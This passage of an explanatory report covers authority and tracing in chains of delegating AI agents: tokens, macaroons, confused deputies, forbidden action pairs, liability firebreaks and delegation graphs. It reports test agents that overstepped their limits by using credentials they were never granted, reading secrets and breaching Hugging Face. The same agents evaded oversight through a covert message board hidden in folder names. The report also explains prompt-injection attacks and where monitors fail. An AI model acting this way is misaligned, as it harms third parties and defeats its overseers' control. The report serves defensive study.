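A payment request with an unknown outcome stays in quarantine. The software releases the money only after it gets authenticated evidence that the payment failed, however long that takes. If it can never get that evidence, it writes the money off. The traveller could therefore end up with no new ticket and €200 that her agents can't use.

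Agents that lose contact with one another can't safely draw on a shared budget, because two of them could spend the same euro, so each needs its own allotment in advance. Zhu and Wang prove that their method keeps total spending within the budget as long as every payment passes through a trusted gateway. They also tested it with a model checker and by deliberately crashing programs, but not in a live system.

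### Credentials that can only get narrower

An instruction such as "spend no more than €200" is only text in B's context, so B could ignore it or an attacker could override it. Limiting B's authority requires software outside the model that can block an action.

One way to limit delegated authority is to use capabilities, credentials that each carry a specific permission. In the *AGENTCAP* system, an agent proposes an action and states its purpose. A policy engine checks the request against the developer's rules and, if it passes, issues a signed digital credential, called a token, for that action. The agent presents the token to a gateway, which checks it again before allowing the action. In a sample banking policy, a token for sending money expires after 30 seconds and can be used only once. If the agent delegates, the gateway checks every hop back to the original token. This added little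 delay, about 0.15 milliseconds for a three-hop chain.

Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, let the holder of a token add restrictions but not remove them. Suppose the airline's reservation system issues a macaroon for the traveller's bookings. It computes a code s₀ from a secret key K and the token's identifier, using a function H that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse:

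s₀ = H(K, identifier).

A wants to restrict the token to the Lisbon booking, and B wants to add a limit of €150. Each computes a new code from the previous one and passes on only the new code, along with the text of the restrictions:

s₁ = H(s₀, "Lisbon booking only"),
s₂ = H(s₁, "at most €150").

C receives s₂. To remove the €150 limit, C would need s₁, which it never received and can't compute from s₂. The reservation system has K, so it can recompute the whole series and confirm that nobody has deleted a restriction. A and B can narrow the token without contacting the airline.

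Checking a macaroon requires the secret key, so *AIP* recommends macaroons mainly for simple cases within one organisation. Macaroons also don't solve the budget problem, since A could give copies of the same €150 token to two agents. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) recommends also tying each token to the identity of the program that may use it, so that a thief can't use it elsewhere.

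The other common approach is OAuth, the standard behind many of the "Allow access" buttons that connect one app to another. Under its token exchange extension, RFC 8693, B would present its token to an authorization server and ask for a new one to use with the airline. The server decides how much authority the new token carries. It can also record that B is acting for A and A for the traveller. This gives a company central control, but the server must be reachable at every exchange, and an agent can't narrow a token by itself.

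### Why proof of the original grant weakens

When the traveller clicks "Allow", the authorization server deals with her directly, so A's token is good evidence that she approved something. At the next hop, the server issues a new token. C can verify the server's signature on it but has no direct evidence of what the traveller approved.

*AIP* says that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain, but *HDP* (2026), a rival proposal, notes that the new token can contain a nested list of earlier agents. The list is optional, and it names the agents without giving the terms of each grant, so even with a complete list, C couldn't check that every hop had narrowed the authority. Under RFC 8693, services must also treat the earlier agents as information only and base access decisions on the current one. If the airline and the assistant's maker use different authorization servers, the airline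 must already have agreed to trust the maker's server.

*HDP* would keep the chain's whole history in one token that agents could only add to. Any service could then check the chain without contacting a server. The token would show who delegated to whom, which also matters for tracing the chain afterwards, but the service would still need separate rules about what each agent may do.

Many systems have neither kind of protection. An O'Reilly article by a developer of *AIP* says that each hop typically either reuses the original token, which gives the next agent too much power, or has no token, which leaves the hop untracked. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6% run agents on shared keys, and the rest let them use people's credentials.

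Dantuluri and Sundi examined three popular toolkits for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none limits delegated authority by default, though developers can add limits to any of them. They also read the July 2026 rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Those rules tie each token to one server, but they don't require narrower authority at each hop or a record that spans agents. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells access controls for agents, and they ran a test only on LangGraph.

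They also simulated a compromised subagent in a system with 8,100 possible actions. A subagent that inherited its parent's full credential could take all of them, but one with attenuated tokens could take 1.5 on average. That average is low mostly because the simulated tasks were small. The more useful result is that what the subagent could do depended only on its task, so a company could add thousands of tools without making a compromised subagent more dangerous.

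### Where the standards stand

As of late 2026, there is no finished standard for checking a long chain. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has several competing drafts. The broadest is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues at companies including OpenAI, Okta and Amazon's cloud business. It describes how to apply OAuth and other existing standards to agents without inventing new protocols. An IETF working group adopted the proposal, and by September a draft under the group's own name had replaced the original.

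Other drafts deal specifically with chains:

| Draft | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* | The OAuth token carries a verifiable record of each delegation |
| Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* | An agent derives an equal or narrower token by itself, within limits on depth and lifetime |
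| IETF's *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026) | Each grant has a cryptographic link to its parent, and the service checks scope, depth and expiry without contacting a server |

Under another IETF draft, each agent signs a restricted token for the next, and the service checks the whole series in order. Anyone can submit a draft, and submission doesn't mean the IETF supports it. Niyikiza's proposal, for example, was still an individual submission in June. The drafts overlap, so two companies could each adopt a different one and be unable to check each other's chains.

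The IETF also held a meeting in July on whether to start a working group for communication between agents. According to the *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*, participants strongly supported forming a group but not the scope the organisers had proposed.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February, its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or change with each task, and how to issue and revoke its keys. Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI is the US government's current term for AI), summarizes the comments, and NIST says there that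 it will release more material on a rolling basis.

*AIP* and several other proposals agree that a chain should keep its history, narrow the authority passed on at each hop and tie that authority to a task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cautions that this is an intuition shared by a few early sources and not yet a consensus.

### The confused deputy

Attenuation limits the authority that A passes to B, but B may also have authority of its own. In 1988 the computer scientist Norm Hardy described a shared computer whose compiler had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user entered the name of the system's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records. Hardy called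 the compiler a confused deputy.

Suppose B belongs to a travel agency that lets it charge up to €5,000 to the agency's own account. A asks B for a ticket that costs €450. If B pays from the agency's account, the €200 limit on A's grant does not restrict the purchase, and a lower limit would not either.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a precise definition. If R is the set of permitted pairs of user and resource, a confused deputy accesses a resource x for which

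(requester, x) ∉ R and (agent, x) ∈ R.

In one example, an employee who has no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent has access and provides them.

The remedy is to let B use only the authority that it and the requester share. *Bounded Agents* does this by calculating, at each hop, the overlap between what the previous agent passed on and what the next agent's role allows. In the trip example, the limits are €200 and €5,000, so the overlap is €200 and the payment fails. A capability system can get the same result if it requires B to present A's token with the payment and refuses the agency's credential.

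B still needs the agency's credential for the agency's own work, so each request needs the right credential. If the model chooses it, a persuasive or forged message could change that choice. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes how a compromised agent with few permissions could forge a message that an agent with more permissions accepts as legitimate. The software that delivers the request should therefore choose and attach the credential.

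This also affects how developers divide authority. The O'Reilly article recommends that when a payer asks a bookkeeper agent to make a payment through a banking agent, only the banking agent should be able to move money. The bookkeeper needs to know only that the payer is authorized, and the banking agent needs to know only that the bookkeeper is authorized. This protects against the bookkeeper trying to pay someone directly. But the banking agent would then be a powerful deputy that relies on what the bookkeeper tells it, so it should also receive proof of what the payer approved.

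Reid and colleagues note that where agents can create other agents, one that lacks a permission could launch a new agent that has it and assign that agent the task it was itself forbidden to do. Software can prevent this by giving a new agent no more authority than its creator has. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got around such rules in another way, by using credentials they had never been granted.

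Prompt injection can also trick an agent into misusing a valid grant. If A is allowed to pay for airport transport, an attacker's web page could supply a false account number for the taxi company. *AGENTCAP* tries to catch this by tracking where sensitive details came from. The gateway rejects the payment if the account number appears only in untrusted material, but the payment can go ahead if the number also appears in the traveller's request.

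Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the full system on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. The attacks' success rate fell from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4, and from 45.6% to 5.1% with the older GPT-4o. When there was no attack, agents completed fewer tasks than before, by 7.2 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and 3.1 with GPT-4o, because the checks sometimes blocked legitimate actions. The researchers ran each test once and didn't try attackers who adapt to the defence. Some of the remaining attacks succeeded because the policy didn't mark a detail as sensitive or a source as untrusted.

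### Permissions that are harmless until combined

An agent with permission to read confidential files and to send email can email the files to a stranger without exceeding either permission. Attenuation doesn't prevent this if A was granted both permissions and passes both on.

Splitting the permissions between subagents isn't enough either. One subagent could read the traveller's calendar and report the contents to A, and A could then tell another subagent to email them, even though neither subagent has both permissions. The software therefore has to check the combination of permissions used across the whole task.

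*Bounded Agents* does this with a list X of forbidden pairs of actions. Software outside the model records what the agents have done and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden pair. A child's list combines the parent's with the list for the child's own role:

P_child = P_parent ∩ P_role,  X_child = X_parent ∪ X_role.

As authority moves down the chain, permissions can only disappear and prohibitions can only accumulate.

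The system also blocks longer sequences of actions. For example, an agent that can't send a confidential file outside the company might read the file, write its contents into a new document and send that to a colleague's account. The policy can forbid this sequence even if it allows any two of the steps together.

The table shows how well the pair checks worked on InjecAgent, a collection of 1,054 attack cases. The test assumed that the model would always follow the attacker's instructions, so without checks every attack succeeded.

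| Attack | No checks | Complete list | One pair missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing data (544 cases) | 100% | 0% | 39.9% |
| Direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% | 82.0% |

The complete list stopped all the data theft, but leaving out one pair let about 40% of it through. Many directly harmful attacks succeeded even with the complete list because they needed only one permitted action, such as paying the wrong person.

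A developer therefore has to anticipate every dangerous pair. With n permissions there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 for 8 permissions and 780 for 40. Software can help check them. For a customer-service policy with 8 permissions, a tool by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao checked all 28 pairs, confirmed that the policy forbade six, and found no remaining way to combine access to sensitive data with outside communication. The check also showed that the rules had accidentally made one legitimate action impossible. *Bounded Agents* groups similar tools into types, and needed only three to nine forbidden pairs for each set of tasks. But broad types are less precise, and some attacks got through because they used the same type of action as the user's real task.

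Forbidden pairs can also block ordinary work. The traveller may well want an assistant that reads her calendar and emails her itinerary to her husband. A policy can make an exception when the declared task needs both actions, but an attacker could exploit that exception. In tests on AgentDojo, the agents' completion rate for user tasks fell by 13.9 percentage points with the full *Bounded Agents* system, and by 8.6 points when the researchers simulated a person who approved the actions that needed permission.

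The record of past actions covers only one session. An agent that reads a file today and emails it from a new session tomorrow can get past the check, as one of the paper's own test attacks did. Keeping the record for longer would close this gap, but the check would then forbid more and more actions over time.

### Who is responsible for what happens downstream?

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev et al., February 2026) covers both how permissions can limit a loss and who pays for it, which permissions don't determine. In its framework, agents pass on permissions through tokens based on macaroons or a similar format. A high-risk permission lasts only as long as the task and may need a person's approval. "Meta-permissions" control which permissions an agent may grant to others, because an agent that is good at booking flights may be bad at judging which agents to trust with a card. If an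 agent's behaviour looks suspicious, software cancels its tokens along the whole chain.

Responsibility passes back up the chain. If C makes a mistake that costs A money, A holds B responsible under their agreement, and B seeks compensation from C. B can't excuse itself by blaming C. When B delivers its work, it must include signed evidence that it checked C's part.

This can fail in a long chain, because each agreement may cover only the next hop and the traveller can't realistically investigate an agent four hops away. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything downstream, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the human for fresh authority.

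Suppose there is a firebreak at B. If B continues, the traveller can claim compensation from B's side for a mistake by C, D or an agent she has never heard of. That gives B's owner a reason to choose careful subcontractors. If the risk is too high, B stops and tells her that the airline wants to pass her card details to another company.

Tomašev and colleagues don't test firebreaks, whose effect would depend on where developers put them. If there are too many, people may approve requests without reading them, which the paper recognises as a danger of frequent alerts, but having too few leaves most of the chain uncovered. The paper suggests stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions. The company behind B may also lack the money to pay promised compensation, so the framework includes insurance and deposits. AP2, a payment protocol for agents, could cap the possible loss through signed spending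 limits, but it has no built-in way to recover a payment after a failure.

The law on human subagents is similar. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, an agent can appoint a subagent only if the principal has authorized the appointment or made it appear authorized. The agent is then responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. A grant with a remaining depth of zero is the technical equivalent of hiring an agent who may not appoint subagents. The first option at a firebreak is close to the ordinary legal position of an agent who appoints a subagent.

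*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) bases its access rules on a related idea from contract law. A delegator passes to a delegate a duty owed to a third party, the obligee. In US law, the delegator normally remains liable unless the obligee agrees to release the delegator. For example, an airline couldn't escape its duty to a traveller just by handing the work to an AI agent.

The comparison with human subagents fails because an AI agent has no legal personhood. A principal can sue a human subagent, who owes the principal loyalty as well as obedience. If B is an AI agent, "B accepts responsibility" can only mean that a person or company does. As of April 2026, according to Otsuka and colleagues, no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents. Courts can still apply existing law to the companies involved, but it may be unclear which company should be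 held liable.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes an agent's principal, who grants its mandate and can withdraw it, from its owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down. These may be different parties. The traveller could withdraw her permission from B, but only the travel agency could switch B off. On Ferreira's account, the traveller, as principal, is responsible for what B does under her mandate. A firebreak would shift the cost to the travel agency, which would have agreed in advance to bear it.

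### Permitted actions that miss the goal

In the original Lisbon example, C books a flight that lands at eleven at night. Suppose the change costs €120 and C makes it at half past nine on Monday morning. Under the grants in the table, C has permission to change the reservation, the price is within its budget, and its grant hasn't expired. The change passes every check, even though the late arrival means the traveller misses her daughter's birthday.

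*Bounded Agents* acknowledges this limit. Its checks control which actions agents can take and in what combinations, but not whether a permitted action is the right one. They do compare actions with a purpose that the user declares at the start. In tests where the researchers inserted the attacker's action directly, this comparison reduced the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of attacks that tampered with things such as calendars and payments from 90.5% to 12.1%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded added a calendar entry during a task that already allowed writing to the calendar, and the check could not tell whether the user would want that particular entry.

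In *AGENTCAP*, the model itself declares the purpose of each action, so the declaration isn't evidence of good intentions. It only limits the action to purposes the developer has approved. Otsuka and colleagues consider this a general gap, because a credential can prove which agent is acting but not what the agent intends to do. The same gap lets an attacker split a harmful job into permitted pieces, such as the three questions whose answers would tell a burglar when the traveller's house is empty.

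Part of a goal can be expressed as a permission. A could add the restriction "must land by 16:30" to the macaroon, and neither B nor C could remove it. The birthday would then affect the booking even though C was never told about it. This works only if A identifies the arrival time as important and the airline's system can interpret the restriction. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the second condition applies to any such limit. "Keep costs down" is harder to express, because a cap on the fare would still allow the cheap flight to a distant airport that leaves her with a €150 taxi ride.

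A precise restriction can also make the task impossible. If every Thursday flight that lands by 16:30 costs more than €200, C has to refuse and B has to send the question back up the chain, because only the traveller can decide whether getting home for the birthday is worth going over the limit she set.

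## How can a chain be traced and noticed in time?

Suppose C books the Thursday flight that lands at eleven, and the traveller notices the mistake only when the ticket arrives. Every agent has reported success and stayed within its budget. To find where the chain lost her six o'clock deadline, an investigator has to compare what each agent received with what it passed on, which requires a record of every hop.

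Noticing a harmful chain while it is still growing requires records and also someone who looks at many agents together, recognises what they are doing and has the power to stop them. In late May 2026, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board. The company did not connect its agents to the attack until July 20.

### What should a record contain?

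A useful record of a hop includes the sender, the recipient, the original request, the task as the sender passed it on, the permissions that came with it, and the result. It also includes the time and the number of the parent hop, which is the hop that led to this one.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar log for calls between agents, including an identifier for the whole job. Its sample entry has a task number and the name of the skill the caller used, but not the wording of the task. Such an entry would show that A called B, but not that A left out the birthday.

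The records for the Lisbon trip might look like this, with budgets standing in for the full permissions:

| Hop | Parent | From and to | Task as passed on | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Traveller to A | Arrange the Lisbon trip; home by six on Thursday | €300 | Trip arranged |
| 2 | 1 | A to B | Move the return flight to Thursday, cheaply | €200 | Flight changed |
| 3 | 1 | A to shuttle agent | Book a shuttle from the airport on Thursday afternoon | €80 | Pick-up at 17:00 |
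| 4 | 2 | B to C | Change this booking to the cheapest Thursday flight | €150 | Lands at 23:00, costs €120 |
| 5 | 4 | C to D | Charge the traveller's card | €120 | Paid |

### The delegation graph

If each person or agent is a point and each assignment is an arrow, these records form a delegation graph:

```
Traveller → A → B → C → D
            └→ shuttle agent
```

An investigator can follow the parents back from the card payment through C, B and A to the traveller, which shows that the payment belongs to a job she requested. If B turns out to be faulty, following the arrows forward from B shows that the work of C and D also needs checking. Comparing the tasks at hops 1 and 2 shows that A dropped the deadline. The results of hops 3 and 4 also conflict, since the shuttle will leave six hours before the plane lands.

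In a larger system, the graph mainly saves the investigator work. In the earlier tree of 155 agents, each of the five agents in the top layer has 5 + 25 = 30 agents below it. If one of the five passed on a bad instruction, the investigator can start with the 30 agents below it.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, already has a vocabulary for such records, including the relation "acted on behalf of". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that following these links from end to end gives exactly the delegation chain. However, a job with several subagents and thousands of documents produces a graph too large to search quickly while the agents are working. One remedy is to keep full records for risky actions and summaries for the rest.

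A graph of assignments can't show where an idea came from, such as the taxi company's advice that A turned into an order to B. The W3C vocabulary also has relations for material that an activity used and for text derived from other text. These relations could connect the order to the web page. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) applied this approach to 3D printing, where an AI agent makes a decision for each layer and earlier decisions influence later ones. Its users can trace a faulty output back to the prompts, data and decisions behind it.

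### Why ordinary logs are not enough

Companies already log what their software does, but an ordinary log entry doesn't identify which delegation an action belonged to. Suppose A is arranging the Lisbon trip and preparing the traveller's expense claim at the same time. The log shows that A read her calendar, opened a bank statement and sent an email, but any of these actions could belong to either job.

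*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves that if log entries contain nothing about delegation, no method can always recover which actions belong to which job, because two different assignments of actions to jobs can produce identical logs. Tracing software records which action caused which, but this doesn't always show which job an action belongs to. One job can include many actions with no causal link between them, and an action can lead to others that belong to a different job.

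One proposed gateway sits between agents and their tools and attaches a delegation number to each action as it happens. When an agent delegates further, the new number points to the old one. If an action arrives without a number, the gateway marks it as unknown, so an investigator can distinguish an action that nobody delegated from a record that has no delegation field.

Mishra and Sharad tested the alternatives in a simulated organisation with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. Grouping actions by their trace, the number that tracing software gives to a connected series of actions, recovered very different shares of each delegation's actions:

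| Simulated work | Share recovered (median) |
|---|---|
| Parallel searches in several tools | 6% |
| Repeated attempts after failures | 4% |
| Several agents working together | 100% |

The last figure is less encouraging than it looks, because each delegation in that part of the simulation happened to produce a single connected trace. Grouping actions by time recovered more actions in the other two cases, but it can mix up overlapping jobs.

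Because the gateway is designed to recover every action that passes through it, the experiment shows how badly the alternatives can do, not how well a gateway would work in a real company. In a small trial, the gateway added only 247 bytes per action and less than 0.3 milliseconds of delay in 95% of cases. Mishra and Sharad work for Splunk, which sells software for analysing logs.

### Can an investigator trust the records?

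When a chain crosses between companies, each company holds only part of the record and may have reasons to dispute the rest. According to *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), investigators would need to establish after an incident which company released the exact output in question and whether the company before it in the chain authorised the link. The paper proposes that the software running an agent, not the model, sign a digital fingerprint of each output, and that a separate record hold evidence that each link was authorised.

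*HDP* proposes a single token to which each agent adds an entry with its name, the time, a summary of its action and the number of the parent hop. Each entry's signature also covers all earlier entries, so altering hop 2 invalidates the signatures on hop 2 and every hop after it.

A valid signature protects a summary from later changes but doesn't make it accurate. If B writes "changed flight as requested", the signature is valid even though the new flight makes the traveller miss the birthday. In the protocol's first version, every entry also uses the token issuer's key, so a signature alone doesn't prove which agent wrote the entry.

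Few products offer even a basic form of this. *HDP* cites a 2025 survey of 30 agent products in which only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically.

### Channels that produce no record of delegation

Delegation records don't capture messages that agents send through improvised channels. Mishra and Sharad acknowledge that their gateway can't observe actions that bypass it. The agents at OpenAI left messages in folder names, so a log of official assignments would have shown no contact between them.

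An investigator can still rebuild some links from other records. *Transect*, a tool from AISI (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), did this for an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 that had to carry out a machine-learning project and write a paper about it. The main agent launched subagents 79 times, and together they generated almost 13 million tokens. The subagents produced 89% of these, so a reviewer who read only the main agent's transcript would have missed most of what happened.

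Transect used file access records to look for contact between the agents. If one subagent writes a file and another opens it, the two may be linked, even if neither assigned the other a task.

These links are weaker evidence than assignments, because an agent that opens a file may ignore its contents or have opened it for another reason. But investigators can use the links to decide where to read more closely, and the links don't depend on agents reporting their own contacts.

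### Signs of a cascade

A graph that updates as agents work could also show that an instruction or goal is spreading. Each of the main signs has a harmless explanation too:

| Sign | In the graph | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden growth | Many new arrows in a short time | A large job has just begun |
| Contact between unrelated tasks | Arrows between agents with no job in common | Both use the same reference files |
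| One agent assigning work to many | Many arrows leaving one point | It is an official orchestrator |
| A task with no path back to a person | Parents that lead to an agent and stop | A record is missing |

How suspicious a sign is depends on what the operators intended. An orchestrator with 20 subagents is normal in Claude Code, but OpenAI's test was supposed to have no contact between agents, so any contact would have been a reason to investigate.

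The signs would have appeared at different times. Contact between unrelated tasks began with the first replies, late on July 8. Growth followed within hours but soon slowed. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents posted 1,188 messages in the board's first three hours and 765 in the next three. An alarm triggered only by accelerating growth could therefore have missed the board if monitoring began after the first burst. The successor agent's assignments to many others became visible about 14 hours after the first message, and the first successful exploit against Hugging Face came about 40 hours after that. Anyone watching such a graph would have had roughly two days to act.

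OpenAI had launched every agent on the board to take a test, so each agent had a path back to a person. The assignments they gave one another had no such path, which would have been easy to overlook. A graph therefore has to record the parent of each task as well as who created each agent.

Mishra and Sharad suggest another sign, which they call drift: an agent starts to use new kinds of data or actions, although nobody has widened its permissions. In their example, a user asks for a summary of quarterly sales. The agent reads the sales figures and searches customer records, then opens a table of employees' pay and shares a detailed breakdown in a large chat channel. Each action might look ordinary in a single tool's log, but together they go well beyond the request. Drift alone doesn't show whether the cause is a mistake, an attack or a sensible change of plan.

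### How well does automatic detection work?

Since 2025, researchers have built detectors that look for harmful agents in the graph of messages. After each round of conversation, *G-Safeguard* (2025) estimates the probability that each agent is under attack, based on what the agent wrote and which agents it exchanged messages with. It is trained on labelled examples. *BlindGuard* (2025) is meant to catch unknown kinds of attack. *SentinelAgent* (2025) examines individual agents, the links between them, and whole paths through the graph, since a series of messages can be harmful even if no single agent stands out.

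The tests of these detectors differ from a real cascade in important ways. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) used six datasets and arranged agents in chains, trees, stars and random networks. Most of the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The detector ranked agents by how unusual they seemed and labelled the top three as attackers. At least two of those labels would be wrong if there were only one attacker, and the detector would miss at least 997 attackers if there were a thousand.

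The main measure in that test is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacker gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal agent. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but it doesn't give the number of false alarms, which depends on where the operator sets the threshold and how rare attackers are.

Suppose OpenAI had been running 30,000 agents and a detector caught 90% of those on the message board while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted. The detector would correctly flag about 48 of them and wrongly flag about 299 others, so only one flag in seven would be right. Finding out only whether a hidden channel existed would be easier, because finding one pair of agents in contact would be enough.

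Some detectors also rely on harmful agents being different from those around them. *SAIGuard* (2026) includes a comparison with six earlier methods, one of which looks for agents whose messages fit poorly with their neighbours'. This makes sense when one compromised agent joins a healthy group. But at the height of the attack on Hugging Face, over 90% of the agents on the board were taking part, so an agent that refused would have stood out from its neighbours.

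### Why reviewing agents one at a time can fail

Each of the burglar's three questions looks ordinary in the transcript of the subagent that answered it, so someone who reviews the transcripts one at a time would miss the plan.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compares monitoring each agent separately to checking a conversation one message at a time. A harmful request can be spread over several messages that are each harmless alone, so a monitor has to read the whole conversation. With several agents, it has to read all their transcripts in chronological order. A company can do this only if it runs every agent in the chain. Otherwise, it sees the messages its agents exchange with outside agents but not the work those outside agents do. Makins, Angelini and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent AI Control*, likewise found that monitors that examine each instance separately are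 less effective against attacks spread across several agents.

The way a company divides its staff can cause the same problem. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a customer-service department with 45 agents: 15 for general questions, 15 for technical faults and 15 for accounts. A separate team of people monitors each group, with its own software and its own idea of normal behaviour. If every agent begins sending one extra customer file a week to the same outside address, each agent's record changes very little. Together they send 45 extra files a week, but no team sees more than 15 of them.

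Reading all the transcripts together takes a lot of work, and a monitor that reads too much may miss details. A practical compromise is to use the graph to choose which transcripts to read together, such as those of all agents that wrote to the same folder. This works only if the graph includes the folder.

### The warning signs before the attack

The July 2026 incident shows how much can depend on interpretation. OpenAI had several chances to notice before its agents reached Hugging Face:

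| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team observed it |
| June 27 | An alert about agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced it to the test and the message board, but let the run continue |
| July 4–5 | Artifactory failed under heavy use, and investigators found an intruder's account with administrator powers | OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests on July 7 |
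| July 19 | An alert about unusual use of internal accounts | Staff stopped the test runs that day |
| July 20 | Stolen credentials that matched Hugging Face's own findings | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and began containment |

On June 27, the responders knew the two most important facts, that agents were communicating through Artifactory and that they were using it to reach other parts of the network. More data about the message board might not have changed the decision to let the agents continue. After the outage in July, OpenAI repaired the weaknesses that had given agents administrator powers, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand why the agents' communication mattered. The agents built a new board the day after testing resumed.

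Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts in its own report that, in hindsight, some could have triggered an earlier response, but adds that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A team looking for an intruder may treat agents' messages as a curiosity, while a team studying model behaviour may not know what the agents can access.

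OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents by comparing credentials and server names, after other agents' activity inside OpenAI triggered an alert on July 19. Hugging Face had already shut the attacking agents out on July 13 and announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

Even an immediate alert may not prevent harm if people take hours to understand it. In this case, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, but staff didn't begin stopping the test runs until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets, including passwords and keys, from an internal store and took control of a machine that Artifactory ran on.

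### Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents ran without the filters for dangerous hacking requests, the standing instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that its public products use. OpenAI says these safeguards would have identified the activity as unsafe. It later ran the automatic reviewer on some of the agents' transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

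That is reasonable evidence that the reviewer recognises dangerous actions, but OpenAI's claim about the hacking filters is less informative. ExploitGym asks agents to break into software, so a filter that blocks hacking would also flag agents taking the test as intended. It wouldn't necessarily have revealed that agents were organising.

OpenAI also claims that the monitor it has since introduced, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents discussed the board openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI improved its search methods after learning what had happened, and it has not published how often the monitor raises false alarms. An earlier alert also doesn't guarantee action, as the events of June 27 show.

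Under its new procedures, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under this rule, the responders on June 27 would have needed a reason to let the test continue. OpenAI is also writing rules for when to escalate, and unauthorised coordination between agents is one of the triggers.

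Outsiders can't easily check how well such monitoring works. According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, only Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have published information about how they review their internal agents' transcripts after the fact. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag test attacks, but not how often those cases reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor caught every case that employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of agents' output they monitor and the share of test attacks that reach human review.

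### What it took to reconstruct the chain

Wijk and his two colleagues spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done, and used about $400,000 of free computing credit. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so the computing alone came to about $300 per transcript. They also had 1.2 million message board entries, most of which were fragments of files.

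The investigators spent much of their effort recovering facts that a good record would already contain. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times of the actions in between. To find out who had written a message, their AI analysts had to search the transcripts for the matching action. They found the exact action for 93 of 100 sampled messages.

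The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to search every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as helping other agents or considering whether to alert a human. Its agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the team could check in the time available. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators say they could not have done the work in six days without AI, but believe a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

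The choice of transcripts mattered as much as the analysis. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later check found that they contained only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. For the investigators' final visit, OpenAI instead searched for every ExploitGym run from that week that mentioned the message board's location. This simpler search found 1,196 transcripts, which finally let the investigators follow assignments from one agent to the next.

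## What keeps a harmful instruction from spreading?

In the simple model of spread, each convinced agent passes an idea to b others, and each of those accepts it with probability p, so each convinced agent convinces R = b × p others on average. Separating agents, limiting their messages and removing connections between them lower b. Warnings, source checks and a better choice of models can lower p. Depth caps and emergency stops end the chain without changing R.

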